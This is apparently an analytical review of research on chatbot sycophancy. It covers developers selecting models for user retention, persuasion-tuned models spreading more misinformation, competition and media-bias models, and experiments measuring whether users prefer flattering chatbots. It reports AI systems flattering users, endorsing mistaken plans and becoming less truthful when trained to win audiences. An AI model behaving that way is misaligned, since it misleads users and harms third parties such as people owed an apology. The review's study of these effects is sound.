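How much flattery this adds depends on what the developer builds next. Suppose eight candidate models endorse mistaken plans at rates that follow a bell curve, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of three percentage points. The most agreeable of the eight will on average be 4.3 points above 20%. But the developer selects for retention, and if retention has a correlation of 0.3 with endorsement, the model with the highest retention will on average endorse 21.3% of mistaken plans, only 1.3 points more than the 20% average.

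If the next eight candidates start from that winner and vary around it in the same way, the increases add up, and the expected rate reaches about 33% after ten releases. If the developer instead trains each new batch to the original standard, the rate stays near 21.3% however many releases follow. Reformed training could therefore contain the pressure from users, even though it doesn't change how the developer chooses among candidates.

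Sycophancy could still return after the reform because developers also choose how to train. They decide which outside raters to hire, how much weight to give each score and which examples to include. A team that keeps whichever training method retained the most users would pass the increase in sycophancy on to its next batch of chatbots, even though no user ratings entered the reward.

### Models tuned to win an audience

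El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how models' truthfulness changes when they learn to win people over. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

For each training item, the model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty simulated people with different biographies, each of whom picked the message they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of the messages. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' messages with the source material and flagged false or harmful content.

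The tuned models became somewhat more persuasive. They also became less truthful or more harmful in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After the second kind of training, they beat the original model's posts in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

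The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods. The Llama version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. In the version with the 14% rise, the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more per thousand. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the original model's pitches.

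Llama's social media posts, however, contained less disinformation after tuning, down from 7.8% to 5.5% with the second method. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

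The gain in persuasiveness carries over to real people, who chose the tuned Llama model's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The loss of truthfulness may not carry over, because the simulated audience judged only the messages and could not catch an invented feature. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

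The experiment also bears only indirectly on a reformed chatbot, because it trained models on an audience's choices, and a user-independent reward would end that kind of training. The simulated buyers never asked for false claims, yet training on the pitches they preferred sometimes produced more of them. Selecting chatbots for user retention could still produce flattery in the same unplanned way. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the effect, because it varied so much between models and audiences.

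### Misleading investors and misleading oneself

An issuer who shops for a rating gains at investors' expense, but a chatbot user who shops for agreement mainly misleads himself. If his plan is bad, he will usually be among those who suffer for it, so unlike the issuer, he has a reason to want the truth.

The user also knows more than an investor does, because he has read every answer, while the investor sees only the ratings that the issuer chose to publish. Suppose each chatbot endorses good plans 80% of the time and mistaken ones 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the user initially thinks his plan is as likely to be good as bad. A single endorsement should make him 80% confident that the plan is good. One endorsement and three objections should leave him only 6% confident. Asking four chatbots therefore helps a user who counts the objections, and misleads him only if he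 ignores them.

The comparison with issuers fits better when the user wants to convince someone else. A man who shows his wife the one answer that took his side, without mentioning the other three, is like an issuer that hides an unfavourable rating.

Users who want the truth can still be misled by flattery if they don't recognise it. When a bond defaults, investors learn that its rating was too high, but someone who never apologised doesn't find out what an apology would have achieved. According to Stanford University's account of Cheng and colleagues' study, participants couldn't tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable, perhaps because the models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and instead used neutral, academic language. When one user asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called his actions "unconventional"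 and credited him with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Participants who talked to the flattering model also called their chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as those who talked to the critical one. Someone looking for impartial advice could therefore choose a flattering chatbot by mistake and stay with it for years. This considerably weakens the self-interest argument where personal advice is concerned. The argument holds up better where errors show up quickly, as when a program crashes after a chatbot has praised the code.

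Some users may want agreement even when they suspect it is undeserved. Cheng and colleagues draw on economic research which holds that people value beliefs about themselves for their own sake, such as the belief that they are generous or honourable. On that account, users come to chatbots partly for approval. A market that supplies it is working as markets normally do, and would keep supplying it after training is reformed.

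But flattery may please people only while they take it for an honest opinion. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users' preferences could shift once they can see the sycophancy. If so, users would have little interest in explicitly telling a chatbot to praise them, and the hidden flattery that comes from a developer's choice of model would last longer.

Self-interest is also an incomplete safeguard because flattery can harm people other than the user. The flatmate in the antibiotics example had no say in which chatbot judged the quarrel. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined quarrels, participants wrote to the other person after reading a chatbot's verdict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

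The 25-point gap overstates the effect of flattery alone, since the researchers had no neutral reply for comparison and the critical reply told participants that they were wrong. Still, a missing apology harms the flatmate, who can't punish the chatbot by leaving it, whereas the investor can at least refuse to buy the bond. The user may also lose out if the friendship ends, but by then he is unlikely to trace the loss to a chatbot's answer.

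## The view that competition and choice serve users

Two arguments support leaving users free to choose among chatbots. The first is that competition pushes companies to improve their chatbots' advice, because users will leave a chatbot that gives bad advice for one that gives better advice. The second is that people reasonably want assistants with different manners, so a user who moves to a gentler one may be finding what suits him. The first argument requires competing companies and users who can recognise good advice. The second would hold even if a single company supplied every chatbot, as long as it offered several personalities.

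### Good advice from biased advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can get good advice from several AI providers when she can't fully trust any of them. Their example is a doctor who consults chatbots sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

The chatbots have information about the patient's condition that the doctor lacks. Each provider first fixes how its chatbot will respond in any conversation, which represents training and releasing a model. The doctor learns how the chatbots behave, talks to them and then chooses a treatment. Her payoff and the providers' payoffs depend on the treatment and the patient's true condition. The researchers look for Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing its chatbot while the others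 keep theirs.

Their main assumption is that the user's interests lie within the range spanned by the providers' interests. Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, with no negative weights, must match the user's payoff to within an error ε, apart from a constant. The same weights and constant must work for every action she could take and every state of the world. The drug companies meet this condition easily because one company's sale is another's lost sale, so their commercial interests cancel out in the average and the wish for healthy patients remains.

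Given this assumption, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a provider that wanted exactly what she wants, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1, but if ε is 0.5, the guarantee rules nothing out, because 2ε covers the whole scale.

When the user consults all the chatbots, the result also requires her decision to depend on what she learns, not on which chatbot told her. This requirement is met whenever one honest chatbot could tell her enough to find the best action. The researchers drop it in a simpler game, where the user tries every chatbot and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. An employer does much the same when it tests several suppliers and signs a contract with one.

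A hypothetical example shows why the simpler game works. Two companies, A and B, each sell one drug, and each drug is right for half the patients. For each patient, a company gains one point if the patient gets the right drug, gains two if the doctor prescribes the company's own drug, and loses two if she prescribes its rival's.

Company A's chatbot recommends drug A to everyone who needs it and to a fifth of those who need drug B. It is right 90% of the time, and a doctor uses it because company B's chatbot is worse. She prescribes drug A to 60% of patients, which gives company A an average of 1.3 points per patient and company B 0.5. If company B releases a completely honest chatbot, the doctor switches to it, every patient gets the right drug, and sales split evenly. Company B's average rises to 1, so it does better by being honest, and company A can't keep its advantage.

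The general proof uses the same reasoning. Because the gains and losses from sales cancel out, the two companies' average score equals the share of patients who get the right drug. If that share is below 100%, at least one company scores less than 1 and would gain by offering an honest chatbot. The companies therefore stop changing their chatbots only when the doctor is already getting accurate advice.

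### Do chatbots' errors cancel out?

To test how realistic their assumption is, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense would, and used these ratings to represent the user's values. Ratings produced from a hundred rewordings of the same instructions represented imperfect attempts to match those values. The best weighted average of the hundred attempts had about 52% less squared error than the best single attempt. With real people's film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. A suitable combination of opinions from nine different language models also matched individual survey respondents better than any one model did.

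They also simulated small markets with up to six providers and calculated the worst equilibrium for the user. She never did worse than the guarantee and usually did better. In most of the markets, adding just a second provider helped her considerably.

The tests support the idea that advisers with different errors can together cover what a person wants. They are weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the models rated moral scenarios, films and public issues with no user in the conversation to please. If every company gains when its chatbot approves of what users have done, the chatbots will share a bias toward flattery, and any weighted average of their preferences will keep that bias.

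Chatbot companies also have different aims from the providers in this model, who care about what the user does and gain nothing from being chosen. OpenAI wants a man to come back to ChatGPT, but may not care whether he apologises to his flatmate.

Competing for users can make a company less biased, even when its rivals have the same bias. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, show this with a model of two news companies that both want to push readers towards the same political side but also earn advertising money from each reader. If one slants its news, the other can slant slightly less and take all the readers, while giving up almost none of its political influence. Each company keeps slanting less than the other until neither slants the news at all.

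This result covers shared bias, which Collina and colleagues' guarantee doesn't, but it requires readers who want accurate news and know which company provides it. Collina and colleagues likewise assume that users draw correct conclusions from what chatbots tell them, which they list as a limitation. That assumption is doubtful for personal advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called flattering and critical chatbots objective about equally often, and a company can't win users by flattering less if they don't notice the difference.

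### Tailoring answers to each user

The doctor in the example stands for a single user, whereas a real chatbot serves many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. In one version, each provider can set a separate policy for every user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory might. In the other, each provider must use the same policy for everyone, as with a model that anyone can download and run.

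Personalised competition serves every user well under a condition similar to the earlier one. Each provider's payoff must split into a separate part for each user, and for each user, some weighted combination of the providers' parts must come close to her own payoff. In every equilibrium, she then does nearly as well as she would with a provider that shared her goals and had the information common to all the providers.

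The same condition isn't enough when each provider must use a single policy for all users. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the chatbots tell users almost nothing useful. A provider may want to withhold information from users who would act on it in ways the provider dislikes, and with a single policy it has to withhold that information from everyone. A new user with unusual preferences can also spoil the outcome for existing users, which can't happen when policies are personalised.

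The researchers compare their result with an older one about prices. When rival shops can offer each customer a personal price, they have to compete for every customer separately, and prices fall to cost.

Tailoring is safe in the model because each user picks the provider whose advice leaves her best off. But the memory that lets a chatbot tailor its advice also lets it learn what a user likes to hear. If she instead picked the provider that pleased her most, companies would still compete for her individually, but by finding the kind of praise that works on her. Personalisation probably makes competition better at supplying whatever users base their choice on, whether that is good advice or flattery.

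### Readers who enjoy being confirmed

Economists have studied the same problem in newspapers, which also advise people who are free to leave. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) begins with ways a newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can announce growing fears of recession and leave out the earlier figure. Another can suggest that a recovery is near, report that unemployment rose by only 0.2 percentage points and leave out the rate itself.

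In their model, readers dislike slant because it makes the facts harder to find, but they also dislike news that contradicts what they believe. Each kind of dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, from the facts in one case and from the reader's belief in the other. The report that pleases a reader most is then a weighted average:

report = (a × facts + c × belief) / (a + c)

Here a measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and c measures how much he enjoys confirmation. Suppose the data indicate economic growth of 1% and he expects 3%. If a and c are equal, he is happiest with a newspaper that gives the impression that growth is 2%. If a is three times c, he is happiest with 1.5%. If he cares only about accuracy, he is happiest with 1%, and the newspaper has no reason to slant the news.

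When all readers share a belief, a newspaper with no rivals prints the report they like best. A second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant, because neither newspaper can win readers by being more accurate than they want.

Competition increases slant when readers' beliefs differ. If beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper that serves everyone slants its news towards 0, but two rivals slant theirs towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the most extreme readers. They move this far apart because similar newspapers have to compete harder on price, which may not apply to chatbots that people use for free. But Gentzkow and colleagues show that rivals can still slant in a model without prices, where each gives one side of the audience the bias it likes best.

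Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving out facts, so two newspapers with opposite slants leave out different ones. A reader can still recover the whole story by comparing them. If both slant in the same direction, however, the reader learns no more than he would from the less slanted one.

A chatbot's user will usually be in this second position. A chatbot can slant its answer towards each user, whereas a newspaper prints one version for all its readers. The man who told his flatmate to take antibiotics would get an account that favours him from every flattering chatbot he asked, so comparing four of them would at best show him the least flattering account. To get the opposite slant, he would have to describe the quarrel as his flatmate would.

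### Readers who want the truth but can't check it

News can become slanted even if readers don't enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006) assumes that readers want only the truth and news companies want only profit. Readers can't observe a company's accuracy directly, so they judge it partly by how plausible its reports are. For example, a reader who sees a newspaper announce that scientists have achieved cold fusion will probably think less of the newspaper.

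Judging a source by whether it agrees with one's existing beliefs is sensible, because an inaccurate source will contradict a well-founded belief more often than an accurate one will. But it gives companies a reason to tell people what they already believe.

The same reasoning applies to a man who is 70% sure that his plan is good and asks a chatbot about it. At first, he thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or an ordinary one that is right 80% of the time. If both kinds answer honestly, an expert has a 70% chance of approving his plan and an ordinary chatbot has a 62% chance (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). An approval should therefore raise his confidence that the chatbot is an expert from 50% to 53%, and an objection should lower it to 44%.

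The developer of an ordinary chatbot can use this to make the chatbot look better than it is. If users never find out whether the advice was right, the formula in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model implies that the chatbot will approve the plan in 21% of the cases where its evidence points against the plan. This raises its approval rate to 70%, the same as an expert's, so users can no longer learn anything about its quality from an approval. They also get worse advice, even though they wanted the truth.

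Feedback reduces the bias because users think less of a company when they learn that it made a false report. In the model, a company slants its reports less as the chance of discovery rises, and doesn't slant them at all once that chance is high enough. Independent rivals can provide this feedback by exposing each other's false reports. Adding outlets has no effect if one owner controls them all, because they back up each other's mistakes.

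Gentzkow and Shapiro present some evidence for these predictions. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. *New York Times* sports editors, whose predictions readers could check within days, did not generally favour New York's two football teams between 1994 and 2000. Before the 2000 presidential election, television news treated George W. Bush and Al Gore more evenly in markets with more competition. The television finding is the most relevant here, but competitive markets may differ from others in ways that also affect coverage.

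Rival chatbots probably provide weaker feedback than rival news outlets do in the model, where the outlets that check a report know the truth for certain. When a user asks about a quarrel, a second chatbot has only his account of it, and it can't correct the first chatbot unless he asks it too.

### What users value and whether they find out

Both news models can produce slant towards what the audience believes, but for different reasons. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers get slanted news because they like it, so finding out the truth later wouldn't make them change papers. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers would prefer accurate news but get slanted news because they can't identify an accurate source.

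Competition should therefore work best for users who want to be right and soon learn whether they were. Users who want to be right but never find out may keep using a flattering chatbot by mistake, and better feedback would help them. Feedback won't do much for users who mainly want approval, because competition already gives them what they want. The same person can be in all three positions if, for instance, he wants correct code and sound investment advice but prefers sympathy after a quarrel.

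The two models also give opposite forecasts for a company that stops training on users' approval. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, if true experts are rare, requiring a company to report honestly can make it better off without making consumers worse off. The company slants its news only because it can't convince readers that it would report honestly. A user-independent reward could help solve this problem, since a developer that let outsiders inspect its training could show users that it doesn't reward its chatbot for agreeing with them. To convince users, the developer would also have to show that it doesn't favor agreement when choosing which model to release.

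Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers would find a product less attractive if it promised honesty. A company that kept that promise would lose such users to a flattering rival, and they might leave sooner if it advertised its frankness more clearly. Whether reformed training would survive competition therefore depends heavily on which kind of user is more common.

### Different manners for different people

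The second argument for choice is that good human advisers don't all behave alike. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes research by Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Raux compares using a chatbot to asking a friend for advice. Some people respond better when the advice is kind, while others want or need a more direct answer, and softening the message can backfire. He thinks people may want different personalities in an AI just as they choose different friends.

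Some companies now let users choose among several chatbot personalities. When OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, it said that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". If that is true, a single personality is unlikely to suit everyone, which is a good reason to let users pick their own. Raux says developers want to know how to fit an AI to each user but disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

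The MIT team distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In "numerical" sycophancy, the AI shifts its answer from the facts towards the user's belief. "Verbal" sycophancy covers flattery, reassurance and tone. If a man believes his flat is worth £300,000 and the evidence points to £250,000, a chatbot that tells him £280,000 is numerically sycophantic. A chatbot that tells him £250,000 and says it understands his disappointment has changed only its tone.

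A warmer tone could lead to better decisions. Someone who distrusts AI might ignore correct advice from a curt chatbot but accept it from a friendly one. LaMontagne suggests that more encouragement might help a new employee who lacks confidence, while an experienced manager might put more trust in a chatbot that keeps to the facts. But encouragement could also make someone who already relies too much on AI even less likely to check its answers. The team is testing these possibilities by varying the two kinds of sycophancy separately and measuring people's decisions. The experiments are not finished, so the benefits are still hypothetical.

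Tone is harder to separate from substance when the user wants a judgement about himself. A chatbot that tells the man with the antibiotics that his frankness showed he cared is telling him that he behaved well, though it may sound merely warm. Under the MIT team's definitions this would probably count as verbal sycophancy, because the chatbot hasn't changed any fact. The reply could still persuade him not to apologise, and a developer that checked only the facts in its chatbot's replies would miss the sycophancy.

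Users may also reasonably want advisers who share their attitude to risk. Two people might ask a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, when it puts the chance of success at 40% for both. The more cautious person might want it to recommend the move only if the chance is above 60%, while the bolder one might accept 30%. A chatbot that tells the first to stay and the second to go serves both well, as long as it would give either of them the same 40% estimate.

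Gentzkow and colleagues find the same pattern among news readers who want useful information but have different preferences. These readers prefer sources that weigh the evidence as they would, and companies compete by offering different standards for reaching a verdict. They don't falsify the evidence, because that would make their reports less useful to every reader. But when readers differ in what they believe to be true, some of them are mistaken, and a source that shares their mistake may leave them worse off.

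The argument that users have different tastes is therefore convincing for warmth, bluntness and attitudes to risk, but it doesn't justify a chatbot raising its estimate to 70% because a user has already written his resignation letter.

### What users and developers should do if each argument is right

If competition reduces sycophancy, we would expect users to leave a flattering chatbot after its advice turns out badly. They would switch fastest in areas such as programming, where mistakes soon become obvious, and chatbots would flatter least there. New competitors would make chatbots franker over time. Developers would advertise their chatbots' accuracy, invite outsiders to test it, and expect to gain users when a rival's chatbot is caught flattering.

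If users mainly want confirmation, new competitors will bring lower prices and more personalities but no less flattery. Researchers could directly test whether users want approval or want to be right by showing them how a flattering chatbot's advice turned out and then letting them choose a chatbot again. Those who wanted to be right should switch to a franker one, while those who wanted approval should mostly stay.

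If the argument from differing tastes is right, some users will choose a blunt assistant and stay with it, others will choose a gentle one, and many will change the setting depending on whether they want their essay criticised or have just lost a job. Developers should then be able to keep users by offering several styles, without making the default more flattering.

If this view is right, a chatbot's judgement should also stay the same when its manner changes. Anyone can test this by describing the same quarrels to it under each personality setting and comparing how often it blames the user. If it does so as often on the gentle setting as on the blunt one, users are choosing a manner. If it sides with the user more often on the gentle setting, the developer can't treat that setting's popularity as evidence that people wanted to be flattered, since they may have chosen it for its kindness.

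## Do people choose the chatbot that agrees with them?

Just over half of people seeking advice about a personal problem prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that stays neutral or argues with them. People facing economic decisions show no preference for a chatbot that flatters them more than ordinary chatbots already do. The two comparisons involved different amounts of flattery, so both results may be right, but neither measures how many users a less flattering chatbot would lose.

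### Three chatbots and a personal problem

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then discussed it briefly with three chatbots, which they knew only as A, B and C. One affirmed the user's views and reasoning, another offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a third questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, and each person used them in random order.

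When the researchers asked people which of the three chatbots they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected from random picking. The other 45% chose a chatbot that didn't take their side. Anyone who liked the affirming chatbot best of the three should also prefer it to either of the others alone, so it should get at least 54.6% in a two-way choice. With 500 people, the margin of error is about four points each way, so the majority is narrow.

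People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than the rest to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice. Flattery can therefore attract users who don't think the advice is any better. These users are more like the newspaper readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, who enjoy confirmation for its own sake, than those in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, who want only the truth but can't tell which newspapers report it.

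Users may not know this about themselves in advance. In another of the team's studies, 228 people rated how much they would want different kinds of support with a personal problem from an AI or from someone close to them. They valued care and recognition of their strengths much more from a person, but valued practical advice about equally from both. The researchers then had 391 other people talk to the affirming or the neutral chatbot. The affirming one scored about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support and 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognition, with no clear difference in practical advice. A developer that only asked people what they wanted from a chatbot would probably underestimate how much they would like an affirming one after trying it.

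The neutral chatbot was made in an unusual way, which may have affected which chatbot people preferred. GPT-4o tends to affirm users even without being told to, so the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral replies. That step may also have removed some ordinary kindness, in which case people's preference was partly for warmth.

### Whether people say they would come back

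Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring retention by asking people how likely they were to use the same chatbot again for similar problems. In their live experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either an approving or a critical chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Those who talked to the approving one rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and had more trust in its ability and honesty.

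These figures imply that the critical chatbot scored about 4.7 on average for likelihood of return, above the scale's midpoint of 4. On balance, people were fairly willing to go back to a chatbot that had told them they had behaved badly. This is more encouraging for frank chatbots than the 13% figure, although people who say they would return may not do so.

The critical chatbot is also a poor stand-in for a frank one, because it was instructed to condemn the user's actions whatever they were. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, and no outsider judged who was at fault, so some participants were presumably in the right. If those participants preferred the chatbot that correctly told them so, their choice isn't evidence that they prefer flattery.

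Two further experiments with 1,605 people partly avoid this problem, because participants imagined themselves in quarrels where Reddit readers had blamed the writer. They still preferred the approving reply and were more willing to return to its source. But they were reading about someone else's behaviour, and people may care less about whether a verdict is fair when they didn't do the thing being judged.

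Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took its answers as approval. If the same thing happened in Ibrahim's experiment, some people who picked the neutral chatbot may have felt that it agreed with them.

### Flattery over three weeks

A preference that people form after three messages might fade once the novelty wears off. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no chatbot, and the rest each had twelve conversations with one that was affirming, neutral or challenging. The researchers picked topics where flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

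Throughout the three weeks, people with the affirming chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. Their sense of being understood grew over that time, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. All participants with chatbots also rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the chatbot and to friends or family. The gap between these two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, for people with the affirming chatbot than for those with the neutral one.

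The study also provides a crude check on whether people return. About 84% of participants with a chatbot completed all twelve sessions, and dropout didn't differ significantly among the three versions. If people disliked frankness enough to quit, more of them might have left the challenging version. But the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing, so participants, unlike ordinary users, had a financial reason to keep talking to a chatbot they disliked.

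### A more agreeable chatbot for economic decisions

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann found no preference for extra flattery in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of thirty that economists and psychologists often study. The set included how much of $3 to give to a stranger and how many tedious counting jobs to do for pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chose at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing.

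The economists designed one version of the chatbot to imitate ordinary consumer products, and it was about as sycophantic as the 54 other models they checked. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was leaning. The other version had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning", which raised that share to 77%. Each participant used both versions across the ten tasks, without knowing how they differed.

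After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on five-point scales. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment. They also said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They asked for the same one 65% of the time on average, and 1.5 percentage points less often after talking to the more sycophantic version.

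That last difference is borderline statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about three points to no loss. This is weak evidence that people dislike additional flattery, but fairly strong evidence that they don't want much more of it for decisions like these. Participants cared more about the underlying model. They asked to keep GPT-5.2 more often than GPT-4o, by 5.6 points, so a developer would have gained more users from a better model than it could have from more flattery.

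Participants also didn't appear to seek advice where it would push them further in the direction they already favoured. Before most decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann asked them whether they would rather talk to the chatbot about this task or save the conversation for a later task. Participants were keener to talk about complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less keen to talk about moral ones. They seem to have used the chatbot mainly for help, which would make flattery less appealing to them.

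The more sycophantic version left people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but they rated it less useful. So making people feel sure doesn't automatically make them want to use the chatbot again.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Users' preference for flattery matters more because flattery can do harm. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical one, and they were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. With imagined quarrels, the differences were larger, at roughly two points for being in the right and more than one point for willingness to repair.

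Some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, the affirming chatbot hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so their findings don't directly contradict each other, but the second result makes it risky to attribute all of the first result to flattery.

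Conlon and Schwardmann could separate these effects better because some of their participants decided without a chatbot. They compared people who leaned in opposite directions on the same task, such as those inclined to give a stranger a lot and those inclined to give little. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean, talking to a sycophantic chatbot should widen that gap.

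The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap to 0.81, with each group moving about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other. The more sycophantic version left it at about 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from the gap with no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

The most likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot told people things they had overlooked. One participant was leaning towards taking more counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this would earn more money, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. An opposing argument can change someone's mind even when most of the conversation supports their view, because they have probably already thought of the supporting arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the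 ordinary chatbot than on their own.

So a chatbot can flatter its users and still improve their decisions. But the more sycophantic version had almost none of the ordinary one's moderating effect. A reform that reduced flattery below today's level might improve advice further, though the economists didn't test this.

Ordinary chatbots and exaggerated ones also differ in their effect on political opinions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found no effect from standard models on attitudes to four highly polarised issues, but versions explicitly told to be sycophantic, or to avoid sycophancy, sometimes shifted people's stated views. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite Batista and Griffiths (2026), who found that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes.

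Some effects of flattery may appear only with time. After three weeks, people with Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They hadn't spent less time with other people, but they felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points for those with the neutral one.

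The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to measure satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome. The drop would be hard for competition to correct, though, because people who find their friends a little less satisfying might use their chatbot more.

### Whether users can recognise flattery

People can tell a very flattering chatbot from a less flattering one if a researcher asks the right questions. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated the very flattering chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than the less flattering ones. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a very flattering chatbot would exceed one of a less flattering chatbot about 95% of the time. The difference was large for uncritical agreement and fawning but much smaller for excitement, which suggests people weren't simply treating enthusiasm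 as flattery.

This seems to conflict with the evidence from Cheng and colleagues that users mistake flattery for impartial advice. But that evidence came from users' own remarks. It would be stronger if users had given flattering and non-flattering chatbots equal scores when asked directly about objectivity.

Both results can be true, because it is easier to notice that a chatbot agrees than to know that it agrees too much. The man who told his flatmate to take antibiotics would notice that the chatbot had supported him. But he believes he was right, so he would take its support as a sign of good judgement. He would recognise it as flattery only if he had some independent reason to think he had behaved badly.

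Flattery also sways people more when they mistake it for objectivity. In one of their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate how objective the adviser was. When participants saw the adviser as objective, its flattery did more to convince them that they were right and to reduce their willingness to make amends. The researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

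Obvious flattery can make users trust a chatbot less. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana cite experiments in which agreement reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement without flattery increased trust. A developer that chose models by how much users trusted them might therefore remove gushing praise but keep the habit of siding with the user, which people have more trouble detecting.

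### Users who notice and object

Some users notice sycophancy on their own and complain about it in public. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words connected with sycophancy and collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

Many of these users had found ways to check for sycophancy without knowing the right answer. One kept proposing weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it approved them all. Others gave the same prompt to a rival such as Claude or Gemini, or asked a question again with a different slant and saw the answer reverse. Such tests work better for business plans and technical questions than for quarrels.

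In most of the responses to sycophancy that Noshin and colleagues describe, users stayed with ChatGPT. Some wrote standing instructions telling it to challenge them, or phrased their questions to hide the answer they hoped for. One had learned to skip the compliments. About 8% of the discussion concerned prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy. A developer that looked only at retention would count all these people as satisfied, even though they were trying to avoid the product's flattery.

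Flattery can lose its appeal when people recognize it. One user was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it. After learning that many people considered ChatGPT's praise a deliberate design choice, the user lost all motivation and gave up the project. This is one anecdote, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that people's preferences may change when they can see the sycophancy.

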